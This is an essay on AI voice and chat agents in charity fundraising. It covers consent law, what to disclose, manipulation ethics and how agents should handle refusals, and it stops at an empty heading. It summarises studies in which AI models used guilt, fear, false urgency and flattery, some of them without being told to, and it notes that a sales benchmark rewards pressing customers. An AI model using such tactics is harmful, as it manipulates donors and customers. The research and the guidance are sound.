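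In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) requires callers to have prior express consent to use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to cellphones. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial. The consent requirement applies even if the agent listens and replies. An operator can still use an AI voice if it has consent, so Public Citizen, a consumer group, slightly overstated the ruling when it welcomed it as "outlawing" AI robocalls.

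People can sue for $500 for each call that breaks this rule, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke it knowingly, so 10,000 calls without consent could cost a charity at least $5 million. The FCC's rules let tax-exempt charities make up to three artificial-voice calls in 30 days to a home landline without consent, but this exemption doesn't cover cellphones.

The FCC has since considered tightening and loosening the rules. In August 2024 it proposed that callers disclose their use of AI when they seek consent and again on the call, The Verge reported. The proposal isn't binding, but it would be easy to follow. The draft order in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), which the FCC circulated for its September meeting, would let callers apply a request to stop to only one category of "informational" calls. The draft defines these as calls that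 are neither advertising nor telemarketing, so a charity's appeal might qualify. If so, a donor who withdrew consent to year-end appeals could keep getting calls about a new building.

A petition from the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, would have gone much further. On 31 August 2026, the group asked the FCC to allow AI-voiced political calls to cellphones without the recipient's consent, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports the group's arguments that such calls would help political organisations reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the existing rules restrict free speech.

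As safeguards, the petition offered to limit each caller to three calls in 30 days and to require callers to stop within ten days of a request. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (National Consumer Law Center, 2026), Rouzer calls the limit meaningless because so many committees, campaigns and non-profits could each make three calls. That objection is convincing because Olive Cooke's mail piled up in the same way. When comments closed in October, an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order (*Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes*, EconoTimes, 2026). The petition covered only noncommercial political calls, so an ordinary charity would have gained little from it.

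British law is harder to apply. PECR requires prior consent for automated marketing calls, but most live calls need only a check against the TPS and the caller's own suppression list. The ICO describes a live call as one where "a live person is speaking", and an automated call as one where a dialling system plays a recorded message. An AI agent that converses fits neither description, since it isn't a live person and its speech isn't recorded in advance.

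There is a good argument that calls from an AI voice agent count as automated. Data Protection People's *PECR and Phone Calls* explains that an automated calling system dials numbers by following programmed instructions and transmits "sounds that are not live speech", which fairly describes a voice agent. The rule also makes most sense as a protection against machines that can disturb huge numbers of people cheaply. But Data Protection People regard the playing of recorded messages as central to the rule. A sentence that a model composes during the call is not recorded in the ordinary sense, and courts can be reluctant to interpret a rule broadly when breaking it carries penalties.

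The ICO's decisions closest to AI calls concern "avatar" calls, in which call-centre workers abroad listen to the person and reply by clicking on clips recorded by British-sounding voice actors. The ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025) describes fines totalling £550,000 for two companies whose callers introduced themselves as Jo, Helen or Ian. The ICO treated these calls as automated even though a human chose every reply, so a call with no human choosing the replies would seem at least as automated. But every clip was a recording, so these cases do not settle how the law treats generated speech.

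The ICO's published definitions leave the question open. The ICO's Richard Nevinson has said of AI agents in general that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). That suggests the ICO would have little sympathy for an operator that relied on the gap in its definitions. It is also investigating a recent rise in automated nuisance calls, after complaints tripled in three months (Wise (2026), in *Complaints about ‘robo calls’ using automated voice triple in three months*).

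The safest course is to treat every AI voice call as automated and get consent that specifically mentions automated calls. Few existing donors have given that consent, so a charity couldn't use AI to call most of its phone list. Its staff could instead make the first call and ask whether the person would accept AI calls in future.

Operators should not treat a low number of complaints as permission to call. Green Spark Energy, one of the two companies in the avatar case, made 9.5 million calls and received 497 complaints, or about one for every 19,000 calls. One of the complaints came from a 91-year-old with cancer whose wife had advanced Alzheimer's.

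### Five things to disclose

The ICO advises people to spot avatar calls by their slight pauses, repetitive answers and lack of background noise. A good voice agent has few of these flaws, so people increasingly depend on the agent to tell them what it is. The agent should disclose that it is an AI, whom it represents, that it will ask for money, how any paid fundraiser is rewarded, and how to reach a human or stop the contact.

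Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins, unless it is obvious. The provider is usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, so a charity that buys an agent should check that the vendor has built in the disclosure and should not remove it.

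American state laws are patchier. California bans using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that a reasonable consumer might mistake for a human, and Utah requires them to disclose AI when a customer clearly asks. These laws are mainly about commerce, and California's doesn't mention donations or cover phone calls. Britain has no general statute on AI disclosure. The Fundraising Regulator asks charities to be more transparent when the risk of misleading donors is greater, and accepts that a published AI policy is sometimes enough. A policy would not be enough for a lifelike voice on the phone, because the person answering is unlikely to have read it.

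The duty to say who is calling is older. In Britain, a caller must give their own name and the charity's name, and must call from a number that the person can identify and ring back. An AI agent can meet the requirement to give its own name by naming the company that runs it. A first name does no harm if the agent also says it is an AI, but a surname, a home town or a family would be made up. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule requires companies that call on a charity's behalf to say promptly which charity they represent and that they are calling to ask for a contribution. Sellers must promptly say who they are, that it is a sales call and what they are selling.

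Rule 8.3.2 of the British code requires the caller to check at the start that the person is happy to talk at that time. Rule 8.3.3 requires the caller to be clear that they are going to ask for financial support, including in voicemails. An agent that opens with a "quick survey" or a "thank-you call" and only later asks for money breaks rule 8.3.3.

Operators are most likely to forget the disclosure about payment. In Britain, a professional fundraiser must make a solicitation statement, which names the charity and explains how much the fundraiser is paid and how that amount is worked out. The code requires many paid staff to make a simpler version of this statement before a donor gives any money or the fundraiser asks for financial details. A donor who gives £100 or more to a professional fundraiser by telephone must also get the statement in writing, and can then cancel within seven days.

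An AI vendor might count as a professional fundraiser, so the safe course is to make the statement whenever a vendor earns a fee from the conversation. Under *Riley*, US states cannot require fundraisers to open with a statement about percentages, but they can require them to disclose that they are professionals.

Finally, the person needs a way to end the conversation and refuse further contact. The British code requires a simple opt-out message and an end to the conversation on request. Callers must also give a business address or freephone number to anyone who asks how to contact them. American rules require telemarketing calls with an artificial voice to include an automated way to opt out. No general rule in either country guarantees access to a human on request, but an agent should offer it if a human is available. If nobody will be available until Monday, the agent should say so.

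### Model openings

Here is an opening for a telephone call to someone who has agreed to AI calls from an invented hospice:

> Hello, I'm an AI assistant from Calder Voice, calling for St Bride's Hospice. I'd like to ask you for a donation. Is now a good time? You can say "stop" at any point, or ask for a member of staff.

This takes about fifteen seconds. If the person is happy to talk, the agent continues: "The hospice pays Calder Voice £3 for each call, about £6,000 for this appeal, whatever you decide." Disclosing the payment second keeps the opening short enough to follow, and the person still hears it before the agent asks for a specific amount or bank details. If the person says it is a bad time, the agent asks whether they would like a call later and accepts a no.

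A chat is different because the person may have come for help. An invented food bank could use this:

> Hi, I'm the food bank's AI assistant. I can help you find food or answer questions about our work, and I may ask if you'd like to donate. You can type "stop" and I won't ask, or "staff" to reach a person (weekdays, 9 to 5).

The agent should then wait for the visitor to explain why they came. If a vendor earns a fee from donations, the agent should disclose the fee before showing a payment form.

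When correspondence lasts for months, the agent should disclose that it is an AI in each new conversation and on any card it sends. A donor who read in May that Ava was an AI may have forgotten by November, particularly if a card handwritten by a robot has arrived in between.

### What disclosure costs

For years, operators who wanted to hide their bots could cite a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which a Chinese financial company called more than 6,200 customers to offer loan renewals. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to an experienced salesperson, an inexperienced one, or a voice bot that disclosed its identity at various points or not at all. The undisclosed bot sold as well as the experienced staff and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became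 curt and judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

The experiment was well designed, but the bot followed a tightly structured script, and few of the customers can have had a useful conversation with a machine before. More than a billion people now use AI, and Luo and colleagues found that the penalty was smaller among customers with previous experience of it.

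Newer evidence from chat suggests that disclosure hurts results much less. Tannenbaum's sales agent matched human staff even though it opened with "I'm an AI shopping assistant". Disclosure may still have hurt its results, since the trial had no version that hid the AI for comparison. Visitors who dislike bots may also never have started a chat, which would inflate the agent's figures.

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested how disclosure affects persuasion by having 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for a political policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and the rest saw the label together with the chatbot's aim and instructions. On a 100-point scale, opinions moved towards the policy by 12.6 points with no disclosure and 13.1 with the label alone, a difference that could easily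 be due to chance. When people also saw the aim and instructions, opinions moved only 6.3 points.

The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had been talking to an AI. Fewer people may realize this on a phone call with a lifelike voice, so disclosure could still hurt results more there. The participants also had to stay for at least two exchanges, whereas someone who answers a phone can hang up at the word "AI".

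The drop to 6.3 is more worrying for fundraisers, since an honest agent has to disclose that it wants money. However, the card that revealed the chatbot's aim also said that the campaign had told it to hide that aim. Some participants may have been reacting to the concealment, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Participants also rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. An agent that openly asks for a donation isn't hiding its aim, so the drop might be smaller.

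Experiments on gifts and pledges provide less direct evidence. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), about 360 people talked to a charity's chatbot and then decided how much to donate. People with favourable and unfavourable views of AI did not give significantly different amounts, but the result was close enough to the usual threshold (p = 0.07) that a modest effect remains possible. *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that crowdfunding projects raised less money when their creators disclosed using AI, and that the size of the loss depended on how they worded the disclosure. But those backers were judging creative work that AI had helped to make, and some may have doubted the creator's skill, whereas a donor to a hospice is not paying for the agent's originality.

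None of these studies measured the effect of disclosure on donations by randomly varying whether a charity's telephone agent said it was an AI. A charity could compare different honest openings in a useful trial without deceiving anyone.

### Does a costly disclosure harm the cause?

A fundraiser might object that even a small loss matters. If an agent raises £10,000 when people take it for a human and £8,000 when they know it is an AI, disclosure leaves the hospice with £2,000 less for nurses. Donors who weren't told would apparently have lost nothing, because their money would have gone where they meant it to go. On this view, the charity is putting etiquette ahead of care for dying patients.

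This argument is weak because the £2,000 comes from people who would have declined or hung up if they had known an AI was calling. Who is asking plainly matters to them, so by hiding it the charity gets their money through a mistake it chose to create. The British code forbids both misleading donors by leaving out information and taking advantage of their mistakes. The same reasoning would also excuse inventing a matching gift or lying about overheads, because those raise money for nurses too.

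The loss may also be smaller than it looks. Some people who turn down an AI will give to a human later, or to another charity, while a donor who discovers the deception may stop giving altogether. Nobody has measured these effects well, so a charity should not assume they will offset the lost donations, but it should disclose even if they don't.

The objection is partly right about clumsy disclosure. A minute of legal text at the start of a call would drive people away without helping them understand anything, and some would miss a conversation they'd have valued. Customers in Luo and colleagues' study judged a competent bot more harshly simply because it was a bot, and that kind of prejudice costs charities money. The remedy is a short, friendly disclosure and an offer to speak to a human. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later reduced the damage to sales, but by then the person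 has given their time, and perhaps confided in the agent, under a false impression. In the EU, waiting would also usually break Article 50.

### "Are you a real person?"

If someone asks whether the agent is a real person, it should immediately say that it is an AI, then say whom it represents and offer a human if one is available. An agent calling for a hospice might say, "No, I'm an AI assistant calling for St Bride's Hospice. Would you rather talk to someone who works there?" It should give the same answer if it has already disclosed that it is an AI, if the person seems to be joking, or if the person asks indirectly, as in "You sound just like my granddaughter".

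When someone asks whether they are talking to a person, an evasive answer can mislead them as effectively as a lie. "I'm Sarah from the alumni office" is a poor answer, even if the agent's name is Sarah, and so is "I'm here to help". An operator may give its agent a name and a cheerful manner, but should never instruct it in the system prompt to deny being an AI or to change the subject. If a human supervises the calls, the agent can mention this after it has said that it isn't a person.

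If someone asks whether the agent is human, the opening disclosure may have failed. If many people ask, the operator should make the disclosure slower or clearer. If someone hears the answer and still talks to the agent as though it were human, the agent should stop asking for money, because the person may not understand that an AI is asking.

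## Persuasion the agent may use and where undue pressure begins

An agent that has been open about its identity and purpose may still try to persuade people. If fundraisers could only ask for a sum and wait, few donors would learn why a hospice needs another night nurse. Rule 1.1.2 of the Fundraising Regulator's code bars "undue pressure" but does not define it. Philosophers have studied much the same idea under the name "manipulation", which they usually use for influence that is neither reasoned argument nor force.

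### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes competing accounts of manipulation. One holds that manipulation bypasses reason, meaning it changes what people do without engaging their ability to weigh a choice. Read strictly, this covers almost nothing a chat agent could do, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. A looser reading is too broad because it would include a gruesome picture of what smoking does to people, which appeals to feelings and may teach nothing new but isn't obviously manipulative.

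Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are unaware of and could not easily notice. This definition covers an agent that secretly guesses how rich someone is and sets its suggested amounts to match, but not nagging or guilt trips, which people do notice.

Other philosophers emphasise trickery, weakness or pressure. Trickery means getting someone to believe something false or feel an emotion that the facts don't warrant. Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that a manipulator may also play on a weakness, such as a man's fear of looking mean. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug to keep the peace after the doctor makes clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The doctor hasn't deceived the patient, but has made refusing awkward for a reason unrelated to the drug.

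None of these accounts covers every case, and some philosophers doubt that any definition could. Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethicists can often do without a definition. They can identify the feature that makes an influence look manipulative and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. An operator can do this for each tactic its agent might use.

Many of the accounts also assume that the manipulator has intentions, which makes them hard to apply to software. Michael Klenk's is easier to apply because he argues that manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which someone uses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to act. This fits rather well an operator that trains an agent only on which replies come before a payment.

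### Three tests for a tactic

These accounts suggest three questions:

1. Is the claim true, including anything it implies?
2. Would the tactic still work if the agent explained what it was doing and why?
3. Does the tactic give the person a reason to pay, or does it only make refusing more unpleasant?

A tactic should pass all three questions, since each one misses something. "We'll publish the names of everyone on your street who gave" may be true and is open, but its main effect is to make refusing embarrassing. An agent might ask people early on whether they think of themselves as generous, so that a later refusal will feel inconsistent. It has claimed nothing false, but few people would answer if it explained the purpose of the question. An invented statistic about hungry children seems to offer an excellent reason to donate, but it fails because it is invented.

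The third question also covers most attempts to exploit a weakness, because loneliness or a recent diagnosis may make people easier to persuade without giving them a reason to donate.

An agent can pass the tests and still be too persistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who doesn't want them is probably not manipulating that person, but rule 1.1.2 separately bars unreasonably persistent approaches.

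Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, for instance when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But the justification is much weaker if there was an honest way to prevent the harm. This weakens the argument a fundraiser might make that a guilt trip is a very small wrong compared with a child's death, because a charity can nearly always make an honest appeal instead. The experiments with AI described below suggest that factual appeals work well.

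### Donors who pay to escape discomfort

The third test may seem too strict, because any request makes refusing a little unpleasant. Two field experiments give some idea of how unpleasant.

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) reports an experiment in which solicitors visited 7,668 households near Chicago for either a well-regarded local children's hospital or an unfamiliar out-of-state charity. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before that gave the hour of the visit, and a third group's flyer also had a box to tick if they did not want a visit. The plain flyer cut the share of households that opened the door by 9%, and the flyer with the box cut it by 23%. If people enjoyed giving, a warning should have raised that share, because they would have made sure they were in.

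The plain flyer did not reduce giving, but with the tick-box, the share of households that gave fell by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. Almost all the lost gifts were $10 or less. Only one household in the experiment gave by post or online, so the people who avoided the solicitor were not just choosing a more convenient way to give.

To estimate what refusing costs people, the researchers modelled the discomfort as highest for someone who gives nothing and falling steadily to zero as the gift reaches an acceptable size:

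> discomfort = S × (acceptable gift − actual gift), or zero if the actual gift is at least the acceptable one

S is the discomfort caused by each missing dollar. Refusing altogether was estimated to feel as bad as losing about $3.80 when the request was for the hospital and about $1.40 when it was for the other charity.

Suppose $10 is an acceptable gift to a hospital, and a person asked at the door feels 38 cents' worth of discomfort for each dollar they fall short. One woman values each dollar the hospital receives at 70 cents, so she gives nothing if nobody comes to the door. If a solicitor does come, each dollar she gives up to $10 brings her 70 cents of satisfaction and spares her 38 cents of discomfort, so she gives $10. She is 80 cents better off than if she had refused, but $3 worse off than if nobody had come. Her neighbour, who cares nothing for the hospital, refuses and feels the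 full $3.80 of discomfort.

The researchers estimate that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the solicitor. They also estimate that the average visit for the hospital left a household $1.10 worse off and raised only 24 cents net. These estimates depend on the model, so they are less certain than the simple comparison between flyers. In a summary published by Oxford University Press (2012), the researchers guessed that their results would extend to telephone appeals but apply less to mail. The results probably apply more to a voice agent than to a chat agent, since chat is closer to mail.

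In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. The ringers either stayed silent or looked at shoppers, greeted them and said "Please give today." With a ringer at one door, the spoken request raised the number of givers by 55% and the amount given by 69%. It also led a quarter to a third of the people who would have used that door to avoid it, many by walking about 70 feet further to a side entrance. Most of them probably wouldn't have given anyway, so they were avoiding having to say no.

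The researchers had overlooked the side entrance when planning the experiment, so they had to infer how many people used it. Later traffic counts support their inference. Trachtman and other colleagues repeated the experiment in Alaska and again found avoidance, though less of it, and none when the temperature fell to 0°F.

Asking shoppers to "please give today" gave them no new information about the Salvation Army, so better information cannot explain the extra gifts. DellaVigna and colleagues would attribute them largely to social pressure. Andreoni and colleagues think that a direct request arouses empathy, which tempts people to give more than they had planned. They think people who know this about themselves avoid being asked. On this view, people who avoid the request are often kind, and some who give are glad they did. Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether such fundraising does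 more good than harm.

An operator can act sensibly without settling that disagreement. A plain request is legitimate even though it causes some discomfort, but the agent should not add to it and should make refusing easy. In a chat, the button for refusing should be as prominent as the one for giving and should say "No thanks", not something like "No, I don't care about sick children". The agent should not ask why the person refused. If the Chicago results apply here, the charity would mostly lose small gifts from people who wished it had not asked, since gifts above $10 did not fall there.

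Neither experiment involved an AI. People may find it easier to refuse a machine because nobody is there watching, which would be an advantage of using one. An operator would lose that advantage if it made the agent sound hurt or look disappointed when someone declined.

### Which tactics to allow

The three tests sort the common tactics roughly as follows.

| Tactic | Ruling | Reason or condition |
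|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Allowed | The person can refuse in a word |
| Facts about what gifts achieve | Allowed | The charity has evidence for each fact |
| Beneficiary stories | Allowed with conditions | The story reflects a real situation, and anyone identifiable has agreed |
| Matched gifts | Allowed with conditions | The sponsor really will pay less if the donor doesn't give |
| Comparison with other donors | Allowed with conditions | It is true and helps someone choose an amount |
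| Deadlines | Allowed with conditions | The date is real, and the agent explains what happens after it |
| Guilt | Barred | It makes refusing painful and adds no reason to give |
| Flattery | Barred | The agent has no basis for it, though it can thank people for what they have done |
| Invented personal experience | Barred | It is false |
| Feigned friendship | Barred | It is false and makes refusing feel like a betrayal |

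The agent should word facts carefully. A charity's agent can say "£10 is enough to buy a blanket" if blankets cost that, but "Your £10 will buy a blanket" breaks the code if the charity might spend the money on something else. A shop's agent should be as careful with product facts and include the inconvenient ones, such as a sofa's width when the customer has mentioned a narrow hall.

Stories about beneficiaries are not manipulative just because they appeal to the emotions. Sadness is a fitting response to a sad situation, and it can help a donor understand what a statistic means. The danger is that an AI agent can instantly invent a moving story about a child who does not exist. The Fundraising Regulator requires charities to show that case studies represent real situations and to make clear when they have changed any details. The operator should therefore supply the stories and forbid the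 agent to embellish them.

When a matched-gift appeal misleads, it is usually because "matched" implies that each donation brings in more money from the sponsor. If a sponsor has promised £10,000 and will pay it whatever anyone else does, a donor's £20 does not bring in another £20, and the agent should simply say that the sponsor is giving £10,000. A real deadline can also mislead if it suggests that later gifts won't help. If a flood appeal closes on Friday because the lorries leave on Saturday, the agent can mention the deadline, but it should add that later gifts will help with rebuilding.

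Telling a person what others give can inform her or pressure her, depending on when the agent does it. If she asks what people usually give, "mostly between £5 and £20" is a helpful answer, provided it is true. If the agent says the same thing just after she has declined, it is mainly telling her that she isn't doing what others do.

Guilt is the most contested entry in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that making people feel guilty may not be manipulative when they plan to do something seriously wrong, and some donors think that ignoring a cheap chance to save a life is seriously wrong. But the agent doesn't know whether the person gave £500 to another charity that morning or is behind with the rent, so it can't tell whether guilt would be deserved. The code bars trying to make donors feel guilty in public collections, on the street or at the door, and an operator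 should apply the same rule to chats and calls. People may still feel guilty when they hear a plain fact, and the agent need not withhold it for that reason. But the agent should not use the fact to challenge a refusal, for example by asking, "So you're comfortable with her going without?"

Flattery works similarly. An agent that calls someone "clearly such a caring person" after four messages has no grounds for saying so, and the person now has to give up the compliment to refuse.

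Feigned friendship is a particular risk for agents that write to the same donor for months. Such an agent can ask about the donor's dog, but it should not tell the donor that it has missed her or would be hurt if she stopped replying. It also should not claim to have visited the hospice or lost a grandmother to cancer.

An operator that bans manipulative tactics may lose very few donations or sales. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version told to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. Others talked to a version with the same hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third group read information cards. Participants could then commit part of a small bonus to a political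 non-profit, an investment or a food supplement, depending on the topic. The manipulative version did not get significantly more people to commit money than the other version on any of the three topics. However, it did change some beliefs more, and the sums were tiny, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The same experiment shows that an operator can't rely on good instructions alone. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the conversations about politics, where 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one. The second version was told not to deceive anyone, but 8.8% of its replies still contained such tactics, most often appeals to fear or guilt and attacks on other groups. Those attacks would be a problem for a charity too, because the code forbids unfair criticism of other organisations.

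### An AI against professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared an AI with professional fundraisers. The figures here are from the November 2026 version, which replaces one from June. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. They instructed the AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Each participant chatted by text for about ten minutes with a canvasser, with Claude, or with an AI about an unrelated topic, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

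People who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group (about 7p), while people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 points more (about 21p). The AI got somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. This should worry an operator whose agent asks for monthly gifts, since a donor might still be paying in the fifth month, after the conversation has stopped influencing her. The result doesn't show that anyone regretted the first gift, because people can forget good reasons too.

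The AI's instructions would pass all three tests if its facts were true, but it is less clear that its conduct would. Participants rated it higher than the canvassers on every persuasive technique they were asked about, including some unrelated to facts, such as building from a small commitment to a larger one or making people expect to regret not giving. These ratings may only reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. They may also mean that the AI used tactics nobody had asked for, which only the transcripts could confirm or rule out.

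An operator probably gives up little by choosing the factual approach. The researchers took it from earlier experiments that several of them had run with 14,779 people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that in those experiments AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, and that eight strategies for getting people to act differed only slightly in their effect.

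The result with the canvassers doesn't show how a voice agent would do when it rings someone at dinner time and asks for £15 a month from their wages. Canvassers talk to people for a living, but in the experiment they had to type. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI. They were also giving away a £1 bonus that they had only just received.

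### Should the agent say less?

In related experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues matched AI models against elite debaters, including four world champions, to find the source of the AI's advantage. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI, it moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did on a 100-point scale. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of roughly human length and speed, its advantage disappeared.

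The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

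So there is a case for limiting how much a soliciting agent says, but its strength depends on why volume persuades, which the experiments could not establish. Each extra claim might add a little to the argument, or a longer list might be more likely to include the point that matters to the person. Both would be acceptable persuasion. But people might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining the claims. That would fail the second test, because the tactic would be unlikely to work if the agent explained that it was giving twelve facts because twelve sounds impressive.

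An opponent of caps can argue that more information helps people decide, and that a cap might remove the one fact a donor needed. Participants felt they had learned less from the limited AI, and some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders. This is a good reason not to limit answers to questions, but a weaker one for sending long, unrequested messages, because other models were far less accurate than the humans, and someone deciding about £10 can hardly weigh 37 claims in 15 minutes.

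A reasonable starting point is to limit unrequested replies to about 50 words and two factual claims, which is close to the rate of the limited AI, and to let people ask for as much more as they like. Artificial delays are a bad idea because waiting 90 seconds for a reply would annoy people and might suggest that a person was typing. The agent can let people set the pace by sending one message and then waiting for an answer. A voice agent needs less restraint because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to speak, and most people would interrupt or hang up.

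It is not known how much such a cap would reduce donations, if at all. The researchers tested the limits only on political opinions, and the earlier petition and donation experiments found no sign that what changes opinions most also changes behaviour most, so a briefer agent might raise just as much. A charity could find out by randomly assigning visitors to the longer or shorter version and comparing both gifts and cancellations.

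A word limit does not prevent false claims, which matter more because people are so bad at spotting them. The code requires a charity to have evidence before it makes any claim that people are likely to take literally. The operator can meet this requirement by giving the agent a list of approved facts with their sources and barring it from adding others. The agent could still mislead people by picking only the flattering facts, and a tight word limit would seem to justify leaving out the rest. Anything that would obviously affect the decision, such as the fact that a gift repeats every month, should therefore not count towards the limit.

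## Hesitation, refusal and when the agent may ask again

After an agent asks for money, what it does next should depend on the person's answer. Sales software often treats every answer short of a yes as an obstacle. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores AI sales agents on conversations of up to 20 rounds with simulated customers, who may put up with more than real ones would. An agent earns points for getting the customer to agree to a specific next step, and a vague "I'll think about it" doesn't count. The benchmark also rates the customer's interest at the end, giving 4 points out of 10 for perfunctory answers and 6 for no intention of buying. Training an agent to raise this score would probably teach it to keep pressing people who are politely trying to leave.

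### What each answer allows

The agent should first check for a refusal, starting with the broadest kind. "Take me off your list" overrides everything else in the same message, "I have to go" ends the conversation, and "no thanks" means the agent should stop asking. If the person hasn't refused, the agent should address whatever they raised before it considers asking again. When an answer could mean two things, the agent should choose the more restrictive reading, because a person who wanted to give can still say so without anyone who wanted to stop having to refuse again.

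In the table, an appeal means one fundraising campaign, such as a charity's Christmas appeal.

| Answer | What the agent does next | Another ask? | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information ("What does it pay for?") | Answers, then waits | One, if the person stays interested | The question and the answer |
| Doubt about the cause ("Doesn't it all go on salaries?") | Gives the relevant facts, including unwelcome ones | One, if the doubt has eased | The doubt and the facts used |
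| Worry about money ("£20 is a lot") | Accepts it without argument | One, for a smaller sum, if only the amount is the problem | "Amount too high", without private details |
| Wish for time ("I need to ask my wife") | Explains how to come back and offers a reminder | Only on a day the person chooses | The day and the channel |
| Polite deflection ("Maybe another time") | Thanks the person and drops the subject | No | Refusal of this ask |
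| Refusal of this ask ("No thanks") | Accepts it and helps with anything else | Not during this appeal | The date and the appeal |
| Refusal of the conversation ("I have to go", or hanging up) | Says goodbye in one line | No, unless the person asked for a later call | The time, and that the person ended it |
| Refusal of all contact ("Take me off your list") | Confirms and says goodbye | Never, unless the person comes back to give | An immediate entry on the suppression list |

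The agent should answer a question and then wait, because people will stop asking questions if every answer ends with another request. Someone who suspects that charities waste money may want evidence or an acceptable reason to decline. In either case, the agent should give one honest answer. If the person repeats the doubt, the agent should treat it as a refusal.

If a person says "£20 is too much", they are objecting to the amount, so the agent may mention once that smaller gifts are welcome. The agent should stop asking, even for £2, if the worry is about the person's circumstances, such as "I've just lost my job". It can still accept £2 if the person offers it.

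People who want more time usually give a reason or a date, such as payday. "I'll have a look at the website" includes neither, so the agent should treat it as a polite deflection. The agent will sometimes guess wrong, but this does people little harm if it tells them how to come back in either case.

The Fundraising Regulator notes that PECR forbids calling someone again once they have said during a call that they don't want contact. The agent should update the suppression list before it says goodbye, in case the line drops. If someone says only "stop ringing me", it is safest to stop texts, emails and letters too, unless the person says they still want them.

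### Silence and "I'm busy"

Silence is hard to interpret because most people leave a chat without announcing it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched conversations with three chatbots for 60 common ways of saying goodbye. Only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, depending on the chatbot. A donor who stops replying after an ask may be looking for a bank card or may have left for good.

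If a person stops replying to messages, the agent can send one more that doesn't ask for anything, such as "I'll leave this here in case you want to come back to it." It should then stop, and the operator should count the silence as a refusal of this request. On the phone, silence may mean a bad line or a confused person, so the agent should check once whether the person can hear and then end the call politely.

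An agent must never treat silence as a yes. The charities that shared Olive Cooke's details mostly treated her failure to object as consent, and an agent makes the same mistake if it assumes that someone who hasn't replied is still interested.

"I'm busy" may be true, or it may be a polite refusal. Under rule 8.3.2 of the British code, the agent asks at the start of a call whether this is a good time, and a person who says they are busy has answered no. The agent can then ask, "Would you like a call another day, or shall I leave it?" If the person names a day, the agent may call once on that day. If the person answers "maybe", or says on the second call that they are busy again, the agent should record a refusal.

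This rule will lose some gifts from people who really were busy. But they can contact the charity again whenever they like, and that is easier for them than turning away a fourth call is for a reluctant person.

### Are three asks too many?

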